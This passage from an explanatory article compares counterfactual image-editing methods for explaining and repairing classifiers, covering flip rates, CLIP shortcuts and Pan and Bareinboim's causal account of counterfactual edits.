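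Bender and Morik count flips more strictly than Sobieski and Biecek. A flip counts only if a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first, also changes its decision. This excludes flips caused by noise that depends on quirks in the first classifier's weights, but not flips caused by shortcuts that both classifiers use. The table gives their blond hair results for a classifier trained from scratch and for one built on CLIP.

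| Method | Strict flip rate, from scratch | Strict flip rate, CLIP | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiDAE | 42.0% | 49.0% | 12.04 |
| SCE | 92.0% | – | 0.02 |
| ACE | 26.5% | 11.5% | 0.01 |
| FastDiME | 12.0% | 11.5% | 1.25 |

The other three methods use the classifier's gradients. SCE's 92.0% is far above DiDAE's 42.0%, although Bender and Morik write that SCE "slightly outperforms" DiDAE. But DiDAE is about 600 times as fast and, unlike SCE, works with classifiers built on CLIP.

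In the extended version, DiDAE came closer to SCE on a synthetic task, judging the brightness of a square on a background, with a strict flip rate of 81.9% compared with 92.1% for SCE. The single direction perpendicular to the boundary, calculated with an ordinary Diffusion Autoencoder, had a strict flip rate of 0% on this task and 53.6% for blond hair. Bender and colleagues used this method as a stand-in for Global Counterfactual Directions because they class both as methods with one direction per classifier. That classification overlooks the h-directions, which give several different edits for the same image. The comparison also left out the g-direction itself.

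Counterfactual images can also help repair a classifier. If changing a person's gender in a picture flips the classifier's answer about blond hair, the researcher adds the edited picture to the training data with its original hair label and retrains. Bender and Morik compared this with projecting the gender direction out of the CLIP vectors. Accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of hair and gender, was 55.0% at first, 66.8% after the projection and 72.3% after retraining on edited pictures. They suggest that CLIP encodes the same information in several perpendicular directions, so removing one leaves the others, while editing the picture changes them all. If they are right, no single direction in CLIP contains all the gender information the classifier can use.

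Bender and colleagues also use DiDAE to search thousands of directions for the ones a classifier relies on. A direction scores a point when an edit along it changes the real classifier's decision and encoding the edited picture shows that the intended component moved. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, the search identified rail tracks as a shortcut. Retraining with pictures in which only the tracks had changed raised the average accuracy across groups from 96.4% to 97.2%.

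### What would happen if it rained

All these experiments show something causal about the classifier, since the researcher changes its input and observes its output, but they don't show what would happen in the world. *Explaining in Style* warns that an edited image may reflect a bias in the classifier's training rather than a real link between the attribute and the label. *LeapFactual* (2025) notes that optimisation typically stops once an image crosses the classifier's learned boundary, which may be before it reaches the true boundary between the classes.

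A causal counterfactual can also require a larger edit. In *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) ask what a photograph of a woman in a sunny garden would look like if the weather had been rainy. Her age and pose should stay the same, because the weather doesn't affect them, but she would probably be holding an umbrella. A method that penalises every unnecessary change would leave the umbrella out. One that follows correlations might add it, but might also make her younger if rainy photographs in the training data show more young women.

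Pan and Bareinboim prove that in a correct edit, the chosen feature takes its new value, features it doesn't influence stay the same, and features it does influence change with the probabilities that the causal process implies. Applying this rule requires a causal diagram, which records which features affect which others and can't be determined from photographs alone. Umbrellas could be common in rainy pictures because people open them when it rains, or because an umbrella company took its advertising photographs in a rainy city. The pictures could be the same in both cases, but a change in the weather would cause an umbrella to appear only in the first.

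Even with the right diagram, the answer may not be a single number. Suppose that 80% of people carry an umbrella in the rain and 10% in the sun, and that nothing else affects both the weather and umbrellas. Out of 100 people, 90 have no umbrella in the sun. If the other ten would also carry one in the rain, then 70 of the 90, or 78%, would carry one if it rained. If those ten use umbrellas only for shade, then 80 of the 90, or 89%, would. The data are consistent with anything from 78% to 89%.

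Pan and Bareinboim count an edit as consistent if its probabilities fall within such bounds. They tested this on pictures of coloured digits with a bar, in which the digit affects the bar's width but not the colours. When the task was to change a red 1 to a 7, an ordinary conditional diffusion model also changed the colours, and a method designed to preserve the rest of the image failed to change the bar. Their method kept the colours and changed the bar's width with a probability within the bounds, even though its training data had no labels for the width.

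This standard differs from the one for the counterfactual pairs used to estimate directions, which should agree in everything except one concept. A sunny and a rainy photograph that both lack an umbrella form a good pair for isolating the weather, but the rainy one may not show what would have happened if it had rained. A g-direction also gives the same picture every time for a given image and class decision, so it can't represent a 78% to 89% chance of an umbrella. To do that, an editing method would have to produce several pictures of the same rainy garden, most with an umbrella and some without.
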